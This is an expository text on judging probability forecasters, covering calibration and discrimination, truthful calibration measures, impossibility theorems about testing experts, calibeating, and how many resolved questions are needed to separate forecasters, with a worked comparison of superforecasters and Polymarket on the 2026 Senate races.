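Luck does not average out in the miscalibration term, because the gaps are squared and so cannot cancel. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are all correct, and she answers 200 questions, 20 at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. Her expected miscalibration is 0.0084. If luck played no part, a forecaster would have to be off by 9 points on every question to do as badly. Machine learning researchers often use the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps. It has the same problem, and for this forecaster it comes to about 7 points.

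A miscalibration figure means little until it is compared with what luck alone would produce. To simulate luck, one can draw outcomes at random as if the forecasts were correct, calculate the miscalibration, and repeat this thousands of times. By this test, C's miscalibration is very unlikely to be luck.

Luck also inflates discrimination. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between 80% and 20% on each of the ten questions would, on average, appear to have a discrimination of about 0.028. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had the problem of small samples in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, where they used Murphy's split to compare five ways of organising a team of AI agents. All five used the same language model, without web search, on 100 Polymarket questions. The researchers had predicted each arrangement's pattern of miscalibration and discrimination,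 and three of their five predictions held. But no pair of arrangements differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### What binning does

Many forecasters rarely use the same probability twice, so drawing a reliability diagram for them requires pooling similar forecasts into bins, such as everything from 60% to 80%. The choice of bins affects how well calibrated the forecasters appear.

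Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster says 60% ten times and eight of the events happen, then says 80% ten times and six happen. She is wrong by 20 points at both levels, in opposite directions. If all twenty forecasts go in one bin, her average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so she looks perfectly calibrated.

Narrow bins exaggerate errors because each contains few forecasts, so luck counts for more. If A had given a slightly different figure for every question, such as 80.1% and 80.2%, each forecast would have its own bin, and every observed frequency would be 0% or 100%. A's miscalibration would jump from 0 to about 0.16, although the forecasts had barely changed. A's discrimination would rise to 0.25, the highest possible for these questions, but would be as meaningless as the miscalibration figure.

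Another mistake is to plot every forecast at the middle of its bin. Suppose a forecaster says 2% many times and the events happen 2% of the time. If her results are plotted at 10%, the middle of a bin from 0% to 20%, she appears to be wrong by 8 points. Plotting each bin at its average forecast avoids this.

Murphy's split is not exact when a bin contains different forecasts, but Foster and Hart show that the discrepancy is small for smooth scores like the Brier score if the forecasts in each bin are close together. The Brier score itself needs no bins, so the choice of bins affects only the estimate of how much of the score is due to miscalibration. An analyst who chooses the bins after seeing the outcomes can change that estimate considerably, so it is better to fix them in advance and report the result for more than one choice.

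### Rewarding the appearance of calibration

Calibration is a poor target for a forecaster, because misstating her beliefs can improve it. Suppose she gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses, and 58 come up heads. She then faces sixteen questions about events that she knows will not happen. If she answers 0% each time, her record at the 50% level remains 58 out of 100. If she answers 50% each time, it becomes 58 out of 116, which is exactly half, and her record is perfectly calibrated. The sixteen dishonest answers add 4 to her total Brier loss.

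Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error, whatever those probabilities are. This is the property that makes a scoring rule proper, applied to a measure of the whole record. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows that one natural measure, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated, is far from truthful. For some sequences of T events, an honest forecaster's error on this measure grows at least as fast as √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep the error to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

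*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor estimating the risk that a tumour is present. If her hospital judges her by a measure that is not truthful, she has a reason to misreport her assessment so that her record looks better calibrated. The Brier score would remove this incentive, but it does not measure calibration, since B is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. The paper states that no known calibration measure was perfectly truthful, and looks for one that is. The measure must also distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, given enough data.

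The problem is harder when events come one after another and each may depend on those before. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines a measure as fully truthful if honesty is optimal under every such pattern of dependence. It also defines weaker versions for independent events, in which honesty need only be close to optimal. An earlier measure, the subsampled smooth calibration error, is approximately truthful. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that honest reporting is optimal under each proper score separately, but not when a forecaster is judged by whichever proper score makes her look worst.

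It is simpler to reward forecasters by a proper score and use calibration to find out why a score is poor.

### Why a forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982) considers what a forecaster should think about her own calibration. He assumes that she is coherent, meaning her probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can sell her a set of bets that she considers fair but that is certain to lose her money. Each day she forecasts the next day's weather, knowing everything that has happened so far.

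Days can be selected by any rule that decides whether to include each day before its weather is known, such as "every day when she says about 30%" or "every day after a wet one". Dawid proves that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days will converge to her average forecast for them.

A betting argument shows why. Suppose that on each selected day she pays an amount equal to her forecast, say 0.30, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. By her own probabilities, every ticket is a fair bet, whatever has happened before. Her average gain per ticket is the frequency of rain minus her average forecast, and the average gain tends to zero over a long series of small fair bets.

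The theorem describes what she believes, not whether she is right. Dawid thought that it caused trouble for the theory of coherence. If it rained on 80% of the days when she had forecast a 30% chance of rain, a coherent forecaster would have to treat this as a freak result and continue as before. She could not start treating her own 30% as 80%, because her forecasts already take account of everything she has seen, including her past mistakes. Real forecasters are seldom so well calibrated, and Dawid observes that no realistic one would have so much faith in her own record.

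The result also depends on her learning the outcomes as she goes. Someone who answers a hundred questions about next year in one sitting may reasonably expect to be badly calibrated on them, because one surprise, such as a recession, could throw off many of her answers at once.

The most useful part of the theorem in practice is that we can choose which days to check. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain. After r wet days out of n, she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the frequency of rain settles down, she will be calibrated overall even if her assumption is wrong. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, checking only the days after rain will reveal the mistake.

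### Calibration against any sequence

Dawid's forecaster is sure that she will be calibrated, but she may be wrong. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no set of prior beliefs can guarantee calibration whatever happens. For example, an opponent who controls the weather and knows her method could make her miscalibrated by keeping it dry whenever she gives rain a probability of 50% or more, and making it rain whenever she gives less.

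Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that she can defeat this opponent by randomising. The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he must choose the day's weather before she draws that day's forecast. If she draws at random between 49% and 51%, he can't be sure of choosing the weather she gave the lower probability. They proved that a randomising forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated, in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes.

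Their 2011 survey gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, played over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and she loses an amount equal to her miscalibration. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy, which may involve randomising. Each day the forecaster can then work out the chance of rain from that strategy and the weather so far, and announce the nearest permitted value. If there are enough days, her expected miscalibration is less than 1/k.

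Nature does not actually announce its strategy. But by von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game like this one, where one side's loss is the other's gain, it makes no difference which side reveals its randomised strategy first. So the forecaster has a randomised strategy that keeps her expected miscalibration below 1/k whatever Nature does. The proof that this strategy exists uses no meteorology.

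In practice, a forecaster can fool people without such a strategy. Dawid notes that one who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, but Murphy's split shows that her discrimination is zero.

The guarantee also takes effect slowly. For a forecaster who uses the eleven values 0%, 10%, ... 100%, a bound from Foster and Hart still allows a typical gap between forecast and frequency of about 30 points after 1,000 questions and about 12 points after 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary sequence may be much easier. Still, a few hundred resolved questions with mixed closing dates are far from the theorem's setting. The theorem matters in practice as a warning that calibration, even over a very long record, does not show that a forecaster knows anything.

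### Could a better test tell them apart?

Checking calibration on subsets of days, as Dawid did, can expose an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra give the example of a weather pattern of two dry days followed by two wet days, repeated forever. A constant forecast of 50% passes a check on all the odd days and a check on all the even days, but fails on days that follow two dry days, because those are always wet. Adding more checks does not solve the problem in principle, because Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can in the long run pass every check of this kind that a computer program could perform.

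Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- The test gives its verdict, pass or fail, after a fixed number of periods, and depends only on the forecasts announced and the outcomes observed.
- Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who announces its true conditional probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
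- The forecaster knows the test, sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and may randomise.

It follows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof again has the forecaster play a game against Nature. If she knew Nature's strategy, she could announce its true probabilities and, by the second assumption, pass with at least that probability. This holds even if Nature chooses at random between several processes, because such a mixture is itself a process with true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that she has one randomized strategy that works against every strategy of Nature.

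Keeping the test secret does little to stop a forecaster without knowledge from passing it. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster who faces an unknown test can treat it as a lottery over known tests, and if each of those tests satisfies the assumptions, so does the lottery.

The second assumption is the demanding one because it covers every conceivable process. A rule that passed only forecasters with a Brier score below 0.20 would violate it. Someone who knew the true probabilities of fair coin tosses would forecast 50% each time, score 0.25 and fail. A sensible pass mark depends on how predictable the events are, but a test that must work for all processes cannot be based on any assumption about predictability. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot show that a forecaster knows the true probabilities.

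Shmaya proved in 2008 that an ignorant forecaster can still pass a test with no deadline for its verdict, provided that the test judges her only on the forecasts she actually made (and leaving aside some mathematically exotic tests). Other theorists avoid this result by requiring the forecaster to state in advance what she would forecast after every possible history. Some of their tests do fail ignorant forecasters, but can take an enormous number of periods to do so. These results are limiting cases, not a practical guide to judging real forecasters.

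### Ways round the impossibility

Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test for several forecasters at once, called cross-calibration. It groups the events by the combination of forecasts they received and checks each forecaster against the frequency in each group. In the ten-question example, B said 50% on all ten questions. Four of the five events that A gave 80% happened, and one of the five that A gave 20% did. A's forecasts still match the frequencies in both groups, but B's 50% doesn't match either, so B fails. C also fails, because C said 99% where A said 80%, and 80% of those events happened.

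With many questions, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do, while an ignorant rival cannot be sure of passing. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes another result, by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, for two forecasters, one of whom knows the true process. Either their test identifies the informed forecaster, or the ignorant one's forecasts were close to hers. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the actual outcomes were under one set of forecasts than under the other. The difference in total log score is the logarithm of that ratio, so the test is close to comparing log scores.

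Both results assume that somebody in the contest knows the truth. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni showed that if nobody does, ignorant forecasters can still each pass a test meant to detect the truth. This matters less in practice, because someone choosing between two weather services wants to know which is better, even if neither is perfect. A comparison can show that without measuring how far either is from the truth.

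Another way around the problem is to assume that the events come from a process in which a forecaster can learn from data and eventually has little left to learn. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Weinstein and others make this assumption. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which she will be able to predict long-run frequencies accurately, then checks whether she does. An informed forecaster passes, but an ignorant one cannot be sure of passing. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) proves a similar result for processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. The drawback is that the test may reject a forecaster who is right about events that don't fit the assumption.

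People do something like this informally when they set a standard from experience. If good forecasting services in a city have scored 0.12 on rain for decades, a new service that scores 0.20 is probably worse, although a change in the climate could in theory have made rain harder to predict.

Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, looked instead at how much computing an ignorant forecaster would need to pass a test. Their test reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a large number followed by its prime factors. If the factors are correct, the test fails any forecaster who gave them a very low probability after seeing the number. A forecaster who knows the true process will rarely fail, because events with a low probability rarely happen. But an ignorant forecaster who could pass on every sequence would have to be able to factor large numbers, and common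 forms of encryption depend on that being very hard. The test itself is quick to run, because checking the factors is easy.

They also describe a quick test that would require the forecaster to solve even harder problems. Weather records do not encode factorisations, so nobody would use either test. But the tests show that Sandroni's theorem relies on a forecaster with unlimited computing power, and Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

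*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, designed so that an informed expert will accept it and a charlatan will turn it down. This is impossible if expertise consists only of already knowing which model is correct, but possible if the expert can gather more information after signing. A contract also requires the buyer to state what the forecasts are worth to her. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* criticizes the literature on testing for not specifying how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed.

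### Calibeating

An ignorant forecaster can achieve calibration, but she cannot achieve discrimination so easily, though she can get it from another forecaster's predictions. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to remove the miscalibration from those predictions without losing any of the discrimination. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

The simplest method uses only the other forecaster's record. Each time she announces a probability, the method forecasts how often the past events to which she gave that probability happened. If C says 99%, and 80% of the events to which C gave 99% have happened so far, the method forecasts 80%. If C continues to be right four times out of five, this method's average Brier score will approach A's 0.160, against C's 0.196. In the long run the method does at least as well as the other forecaster's score minus her miscalibration, whatever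 the sequence of outcomes, as long as she uses a limited set of probabilities.

Their 2026 paper examines whether such guarantees hold for other proper scores. A method that guarantees calibration as measured by the Brier score also guarantees it under every bounded proper score, meaning every one with a limit on the possible loss. The same is not true of calibeating, because different scores value the same discrimination differently. Foster and Hart construct a ten-period example in which one forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

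Their remedy is to be calibrated on every combination of the other forecaster's probability and one's own, which guarantees calibeating under all bounded proper scores at once. The simple look-up method works for bounded proper scores that also change smoothly with the forecast, including the Brier score. The log score has no upper limit, so these theorems don't cover it, though Foster and Hart say a modified version of the simple method works for it.

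Calibeating is the easiest result in this literature to use, since it amounts to correcting a forecaster's numbers by her own record. But the correction is unreliable when the record is short. With twenty past forecasts at 70%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 10 points, so replacing her 70% with that frequency will usually help only if her 70% was off by more than 10 points.

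## How many resolved questions it takes to tell forecasters apart

Two forecasters who answer the same questions will almost never get the same score, even if they are equally good, because scores depend on luck as well as skill. Luck matters less as more questions resolve, but how quickly its effect shrinks depends on how far the two forecasters disagree and on whether the questions are independent.

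### The luck in a difference between two scores

Suppose one forecaster gives an event probability q, another gives it r, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. Because y² cancels, the difference between their Brier scores on that question is

(q − y)² − (r − y)² = q² − r² − 2y(q − r).

Only the last term depends on the outcome y. If the event's true probability is p, the variance of y is p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference is 4p(1 − p)(q − r)².

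The factor 4p(1 − p) equals 1 when p is 50% and is smaller for every other p. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore at most the distance between the two forecasts. Over N independent questions the variances add up, so the variance of the average difference is at most the sum of all the (q − r)² divided by N². Let d be the typical distance between the forecasts, calculated as the square root of the average (q − r)². The standard deviation of the average difference is then at most

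d / √N.

MacKay derives this bound and notes that it is nearly exact over a wide range of probabilities around 50%. The bound is looser for more predictable events. If every event has a 90% chance, the standard deviation is 0.6 times the bound. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the bound is mainly useful for planning. Once the outcomes are known, an analyst can estimate the standard deviation from how much the difference varies between questions.

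Questions on which the forecasters give the same probability don't help show which of them is better, because their scores are equal whatever happens. Adding a hundred questions that both answer with 97% lengthens the record, but it shrinks the average lead and its standard deviation by the same factor.

The bound applies only if both forecasters answer the same questions. Suppose events happen 80% of the time, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 75%. On shared questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.04 per question. On separate sets of questions it is about 0.31, because the two scores then depend on different outcomes, and telling the forecasters apart would take about 60 times as many questions. Even that estimate assumes the two sets are equally hard. MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments that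 asked about different events.

### A rule of thumb

Analysts usually call a lead statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, because two equally good forecasters would end up that far apart only 5% of the time. Suppose we want an 80% chance that a real skill gap will pass this test, which statisticians call 80% power. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time, so the skill gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Setting the gap g equal to 2.80 × d/√N and solving for N gives

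N ≈ 7.85 × d² / g².

If one forecaster knows the true probabilities and another is always 10 points off, on events that are all close to 50%, the distance d is 0.10. The skill gap is the penalty for being 10 points off, which is 0.10² = 0.01. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or about 785 questions. Halving the error to 5 points makes d 0.05 and the gap 0.0025, which quadruples the number of questions to about 3,140.

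MacKay's own figures sound more encouraging. The forecaster who is 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Both sets of figures are right, because MacKay calculates how often the better forecaster will be ahead, while the rule of thumb concerns how often she will be far enough ahead to convince a sceptic.

| Questions | Worse forecaster is ahead | Better forecaster's lead is significant |
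|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 2% | 52% |
| 785 | 0.3% | 80% |

In this example, the forecaster with the better score on 100 questions is the better forecaster about five times out of six. That makes 100 questions useful if you must pick one of the two today, but they are too few to justify announcing that the other is worse.

In the ten-question example, A and B differ by 30 points on every question, so the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. A's lead of 0.090 is less than one standard deviation. An exact calculation also shows that the lead could easily be luck. A forecaster who always says 80% or 20% ties with B in the long run if she picks the right side 65% of the time, and at that rate she has about a 26% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. If A's true advantage over B is 0.09, the rule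 of thumb gives 87 as the number of questions needed to tell them apart.

The number of questions needed also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose A's probabilities are correct and C says 99% where A says 80%. Showing that C is worse takes about 140 questions with the Brier score but only about 70 with the log score, because the log score penalizes C much more heavily when an event C called 99% likely doesn't happen. More generally, if one of two forecasters has the true probabilities, no test is better at identifying which one than comparing their total log scores.

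A proper score can still miss errors in a short record, because propriety only concerns the average over endless repetitions. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested this for forecasts of many quantities at once, such as the output of every plant in a solar network. They introduced 19 kinds of error into forecasts and calculated how often each of five common scores would detect them. At realistic sample sizes, the scores generally failed to detect some of the most basic errors.

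### Sixteen Senate races

Published comparisons often use far fewer questions than the formula requires. The day after the 2026 American midterm elections, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It compared the superforecasters' probabilities with Polymarket's prices for 16 races on the eve of the vote. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket.

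The scores assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. If the Republican incumbent Dan Sullivan had held the seat, the scores would have been 0.108 and 0.130. The state certified Peltola's victory on 23 November with 50.1% of first-choice votes, which made further rounds of counting unnecessary (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). Sullivan conceded the next day (The Nome Nugget, *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*). The original scores therefore stand.

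We can also use the alternative scores to work out the Alaska forecasts, which Good Judgment's text leaves out. If a forecaster gave Peltola probability q, her defeat would have raised the loss on that race by q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1. The superforecasters' average would have risen by 0.022, or 0.35 in total over 16 races, so they gave her about 68%. The same calculation gives about 73% for Polymarket. The Democrat won in Alaska and in all five other races for which Good Judgment published probabilities.

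| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |
| Alaska | about 68% | about 73% | −0.033 |

The superforecasters' lead over all 16 races was about 0.24. These six races account for nearly all of it, and Iowa for about 40%. A different winner in any race would have changed the lead by twice the difference between the two forecasts for that race, so a Republican win in Iowa would have cut it by 0.18. If South Carolina had also gone the expected way, the two forecasters would have had about the same score.

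To estimate the standard error (the standard deviation of the average difference), we need d for all 16 races. Just before the vote, Nate Silver said his election model's forecasts and the prediction markets' were only 3 points apart in the average state, according to The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts*. If the superforecasters and Polymarket were also about 3 points apart in the ten remaining races, d is about 0.05, and the standard error is at most 0.013. The lead of 0.015 is a little more than one standard error. Two equally good forecasters would finish at least that far apart about a quarter of the time.

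The lead is also suspiciously large. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, Polymarket's would typically have been 5 points off, and the superforecasters' expected lead would have been d², or about 0.0026. Their actual lead was almost six times that. Confirming a lead of 0.0026 would take about 3,000 independent races, and the Senate holds about 35 elections every two years.

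The superforecasters could have had a larger true advantage if the right probabilities for the Democrats were higher than both sets of forecasts. Both forecasters would then have underestimated the Democrats in many races, the superforecasters by less. But an error about the whole country counts as one mistake, however many races it affects.

### Correlated questions

The calculation so far treats the races as independent, but they were not. If the polls underestimate a party in Ohio, they probably underestimate it in Michigan too. Silver thought Republicans would probably need "something systematic to be off with the polls" to keep their majority.

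If the differences on N questions all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent questions. For 16 races and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so the 16 races give as much information as 4 independent ones. The standard error doubles, which reduces the superforecasters' lead to about 0.6 standard errors.

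The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, since one election is not enough to measure it. But at any plausible value, adding races from the same election would not help much. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand races would give no more information than five independent ones. Learning more requires results from other elections.

The correlation that matters is between the score differences, and it depends on the direction of the disagreement as well as on the outcomes. If one forecaster is more optimistic than the other about Democrats in half the races and less optimistic in the rest, a national swing helps her in some races and hurts her in others, and the effects partly cancel. In five of the six races in the table, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, so much of their lead came from a single opinion, that Democrats would do better than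 Polymarket's prices implied. Anyone who held that opinion for a bad reason would have gained in the same way.

Even a large set of forecasts can cover too few independent questions. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares 1,756 daily forecasts of interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters scored better than Polymarket on 76% of days, with an average score of 0.135 against 0.159 (lower is better), and a second analysis gave a similar result. But daily forecasts of the same meeting share a single outcome, and a forecaster who is right about it on Monday will usually still be right on Tuesday. The four banks together hold about 32 scheduled meetings a year, so the number of independent questions is much closer to the number of meetings than to 1,756. It may be even lower than the number of meetings, because the banks react to the same world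 economy.

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each meeting or election and treat each average as one observation. This leaves few observations, which accurately reflects how much evidence there is.

Another weakness of the Senate comparison is that it depends on when Good Judgment read the prices. Good Judgment put Polymarket's figure for Kansas at 38% a week before the vote and 53% on the eve of it. The Daily Beast's *Prediction Markets Forecast Trump’s Worst Nightmare*, published just before the vote, gives 63% for Kansas and has the Democrat a few points ahead in Iowa, where Good Judgment had him at 43%. If we use the article's prices for the five races that are also in the table, reading "a few points" as 52%, Polymarket's average falls to about 0.091 and the superforecasters' lead to about 0.005. Neither moment is wrong, so analysts should choose one in advance,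 as they should the scoring rule.

### Small edges over a market

Developers of AI forecasters have a harder version of the same problem, because they want to know whether a system can beat a market that is already good. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, whose Foresight Arena scores an AI system by its lead over the Polymarket price, calculated how many predictions this would take. They assumed that the system's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points and that the events have probabilities close to 50%. They used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the system is better than the market, so their constant is 6.18 instead of the two-sided rule's 7.85. For a true edge g, the number of predictions needed is N ≈ 0.139/g².

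Detecting an edge of 0.05 takes 56 predictions, an edge of 0.02 takes about 350, an edge of 0.01 about 1,400, and an edge of 0.005 about 5,600. Foresight Arena has about seven questions per round, so detecting an edge of 0.01 would take 199 rounds, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think could fit into a year.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated a contest of 50 rounds, or about 350 predictions for each system. Three of the simulated systems had some knowledge of the true probabilities, and they finished ahead of the market by between 0.003 and 0.005. None of these leads was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. Detecting gaps of the size found in the simulation, from 0.003 to 0.008, would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions. The simulated systems are named after real language models, but the results don't measure how those models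 perform. They say that live results will follow.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed distance of 15 points. A system that was 15 points from the price and whose probabilities were always right would have an edge of 0.0225, so if its edge is only 0.005, most of its disagreement with the market must be error. A more careful system that moved only 7 points from the price, and was right to do so, would have the same 0.005 edge and need only about 1,240 predictions. A developer can therefore shorten the test by reducing the system's unjustified disagreements with the market.

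Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest a different shortcut, which is to score only the markets where the system disagrees substantially with the price. They write at one point that boldness shrinks the standard error, but by their own formula the standard error grows in proportion to the forecast's distance from the price. Bold forecasts help because, when the system is right, its edge grows with the square of that distance, though a system that is wrong also loses faster.

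All these figures assume that markets are independent. For rounds with several markets on one election, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend methods that treat related markets as a block. They do not estimate how many more predictions these methods would require.

### Many entrants

When many forecasters compete, the winner's lead is weaker evidence of skill, because someone in a large group is bound to be lucky. MacKay's margin in the 2010 World Cup tournament was 0.002, and he estimates that a winner would need a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. The top 15 to 20 players were so close that he could rank each of them only to within three to five places.

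The winner of a large tournament is not necessarily likely to be one of the best forecasters. David Aldous showed this by simulation in *A prediction tournament paradox*, a 2021 paper that MacKay cites. Better forecasters tend to beat worse ones head to head, but if the field includes some extremely accurate people, the winner will often be somebody less accurate.

Suppose 500 people forecast 100 independent events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A hundred of them know this and always say 50%. The others are in four groups of 100, whose members are off by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points respectively on every question. Each member errs in a random direction each time. The table gives each group's expected Brier score and the score its luckiest member will typically get.

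| Error | Expected score | Typical best score of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 points | 0.253 | 0.240 |
| 10 points | 0.260 | 0.235 |
| 15 points | 0.273 | 0.235 |
| 20 points | 0.290 | 0.240 |

The winner will most likely be someone whose forecasts are off by 10 or 15 percentage points. People who know the true probabilities always score exactly 0.25, so luck can't improve their scores. Those who are wrong do worse on average, but their scores vary, and in a group of a hundred the luckiest will score about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. Longer contests help because the variation in average scores falls with the square root of the number of questions, while the average penalty for being wrong stays the same. With 10,000 questions, the winner's error would typically be one or two percentage points.

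Analysts who test many forecasters against a benchmark have to allow for some of them beating it by luck. If 500 forecasters were all exactly as good as a market, about 25 would still pass a one-sided 5% test for beating it. One common correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the forecasters declared better. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark ForecastBench, applied this correction to 527 entries and found that none was significantly better than the market price. For just one of that many entries to be declared better, its result would normally have to be one that luck produces only about once in 10,000 tries.

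Two entries did pass a test without the correction: an AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Chance alone would produce a result as strong as the AI system's 0.4% of the time, and one as strong as the superforecasters' 1.7% of the time. *The copier line* argues that it is fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had named them in advance. This is a good argument if they were named before the forecasts used in the test were made, because picking the leader from a leaderboard and testing only that entry is in effect testing every entry.

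Different comparisons of forecasts for the 2026 midterms favored different forecasters. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, ranked his own model first for individual House races and second for the Senate, behind Silver's. The next day Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, cited a newspaper's comparison as further support. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, was surprised to find that Polymarket had beaten Silver's model in the House, and warned that this was a single contest. Good Judgment ranked its superforecasters ahead of Polymarket in the Senate.

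These results can all be true. There were many forecasters, two chambers, and several ways to score and date a forecast, so different forecasters could come first on different measures. Democrats also did very well that night, which favoured the forecasters who had been most optimistic about them.

### Checking a growing record

People check a track record more than once as it grows, but the usual 5% test allows for only one check, after a number of questions fixed in advance. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and an analyst tests the difference between them after every 100 questions, stopping as soon as it is significant. She has about a 19% chance of declaring a winner by the thousandth question, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, she will eventually declare one.

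Foresight Arena publishes every forecast and score so that anyone can recompute the statistics at any time. This is good for transparency, but it also encourages repeated testing, and its sample-size formula assumes a single planned test.

Some tests remain valid however often an analyst checks the results. They resemble the Kelly betting that connects the log score to gambling. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, on each question, that forecaster A will get a lower loss than forecaster B. She chooses a stake between 0 and 1 before each outcome is known, and her money is then multiplied by 1 plus the stake times A's lead, which is B's loss minus A's. If A is no better than B on any question, her money does not grow on average, whatever stakes she picks, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore check after every question and conclude that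 A is better as soon as the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of reaching that conclusion when A is no better on any question.

For the forecaster who knows the true probabilities and a rival who is 10 points off, the best stake is about 1. The gambler's money then grows by about 0.5% per question and takes roughly 600 questions on average to reach 20. That is close to the 620 or so that a one-sided test with a single look needs for 80% power, even though the analyst can check the gambler's money at any time. But the average of 600 assumes the best stake, which depends on the skill gap, and the analyst does not know that gap in advance. A poorly chosen stake slows the growth, and even with the best stake some runs will take much longer than 600 questions.

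Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel developed tests of this type for probability forecasts. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas constructed a range for one forecaster's average lead over another that is simultaneously valid at every point in the record. Their range is more useful, since a forecaster may be better on some questions and worse on others, and a client usually wants to know who has been better on average.

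### Skill that lasts

Comparing rankings across periods can detect skill without separating any particular pair of forecasters. If rankings were pure luck, a forecaster's rank in one period would not predict her rank in the next, and of 60 people in the top 2% of a large tournament one year, only about one would be in the top 2% again the next.

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran tournaments on world events from 2011, did this check on a large scale. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that the people it had picked as superforecasters stayed far ahead of other participants in later years, which is strong evidence that their early success was not pure luck. However, the project also teamed superforecasters together, which may have made them better and could explain part of their later success.

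Suppose forecasters' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the Brier score, and luck over a year of 100 questions also has a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected correlation between one year's scores and the next is the share of the variance that comes from skill, which is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.01²), or 50%. With 200 forecasters, a correlation of 0.5 is about seven standard errors from zero, so we could be almost certain that forecasters differ in skill. But showing that one forecaster is better than another by 0.01 would take about 785 questions if their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points.

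The same calculation shows how far to discount an impressive record. In this example, a forecaster who beats the average by 0.03 in one year should expect to beat it by about 0.015 in the next. The discount is larger for shorter records. After 10 questions, the variance due to luck is ten times as large, so only about 9% of a lead is likely to last.

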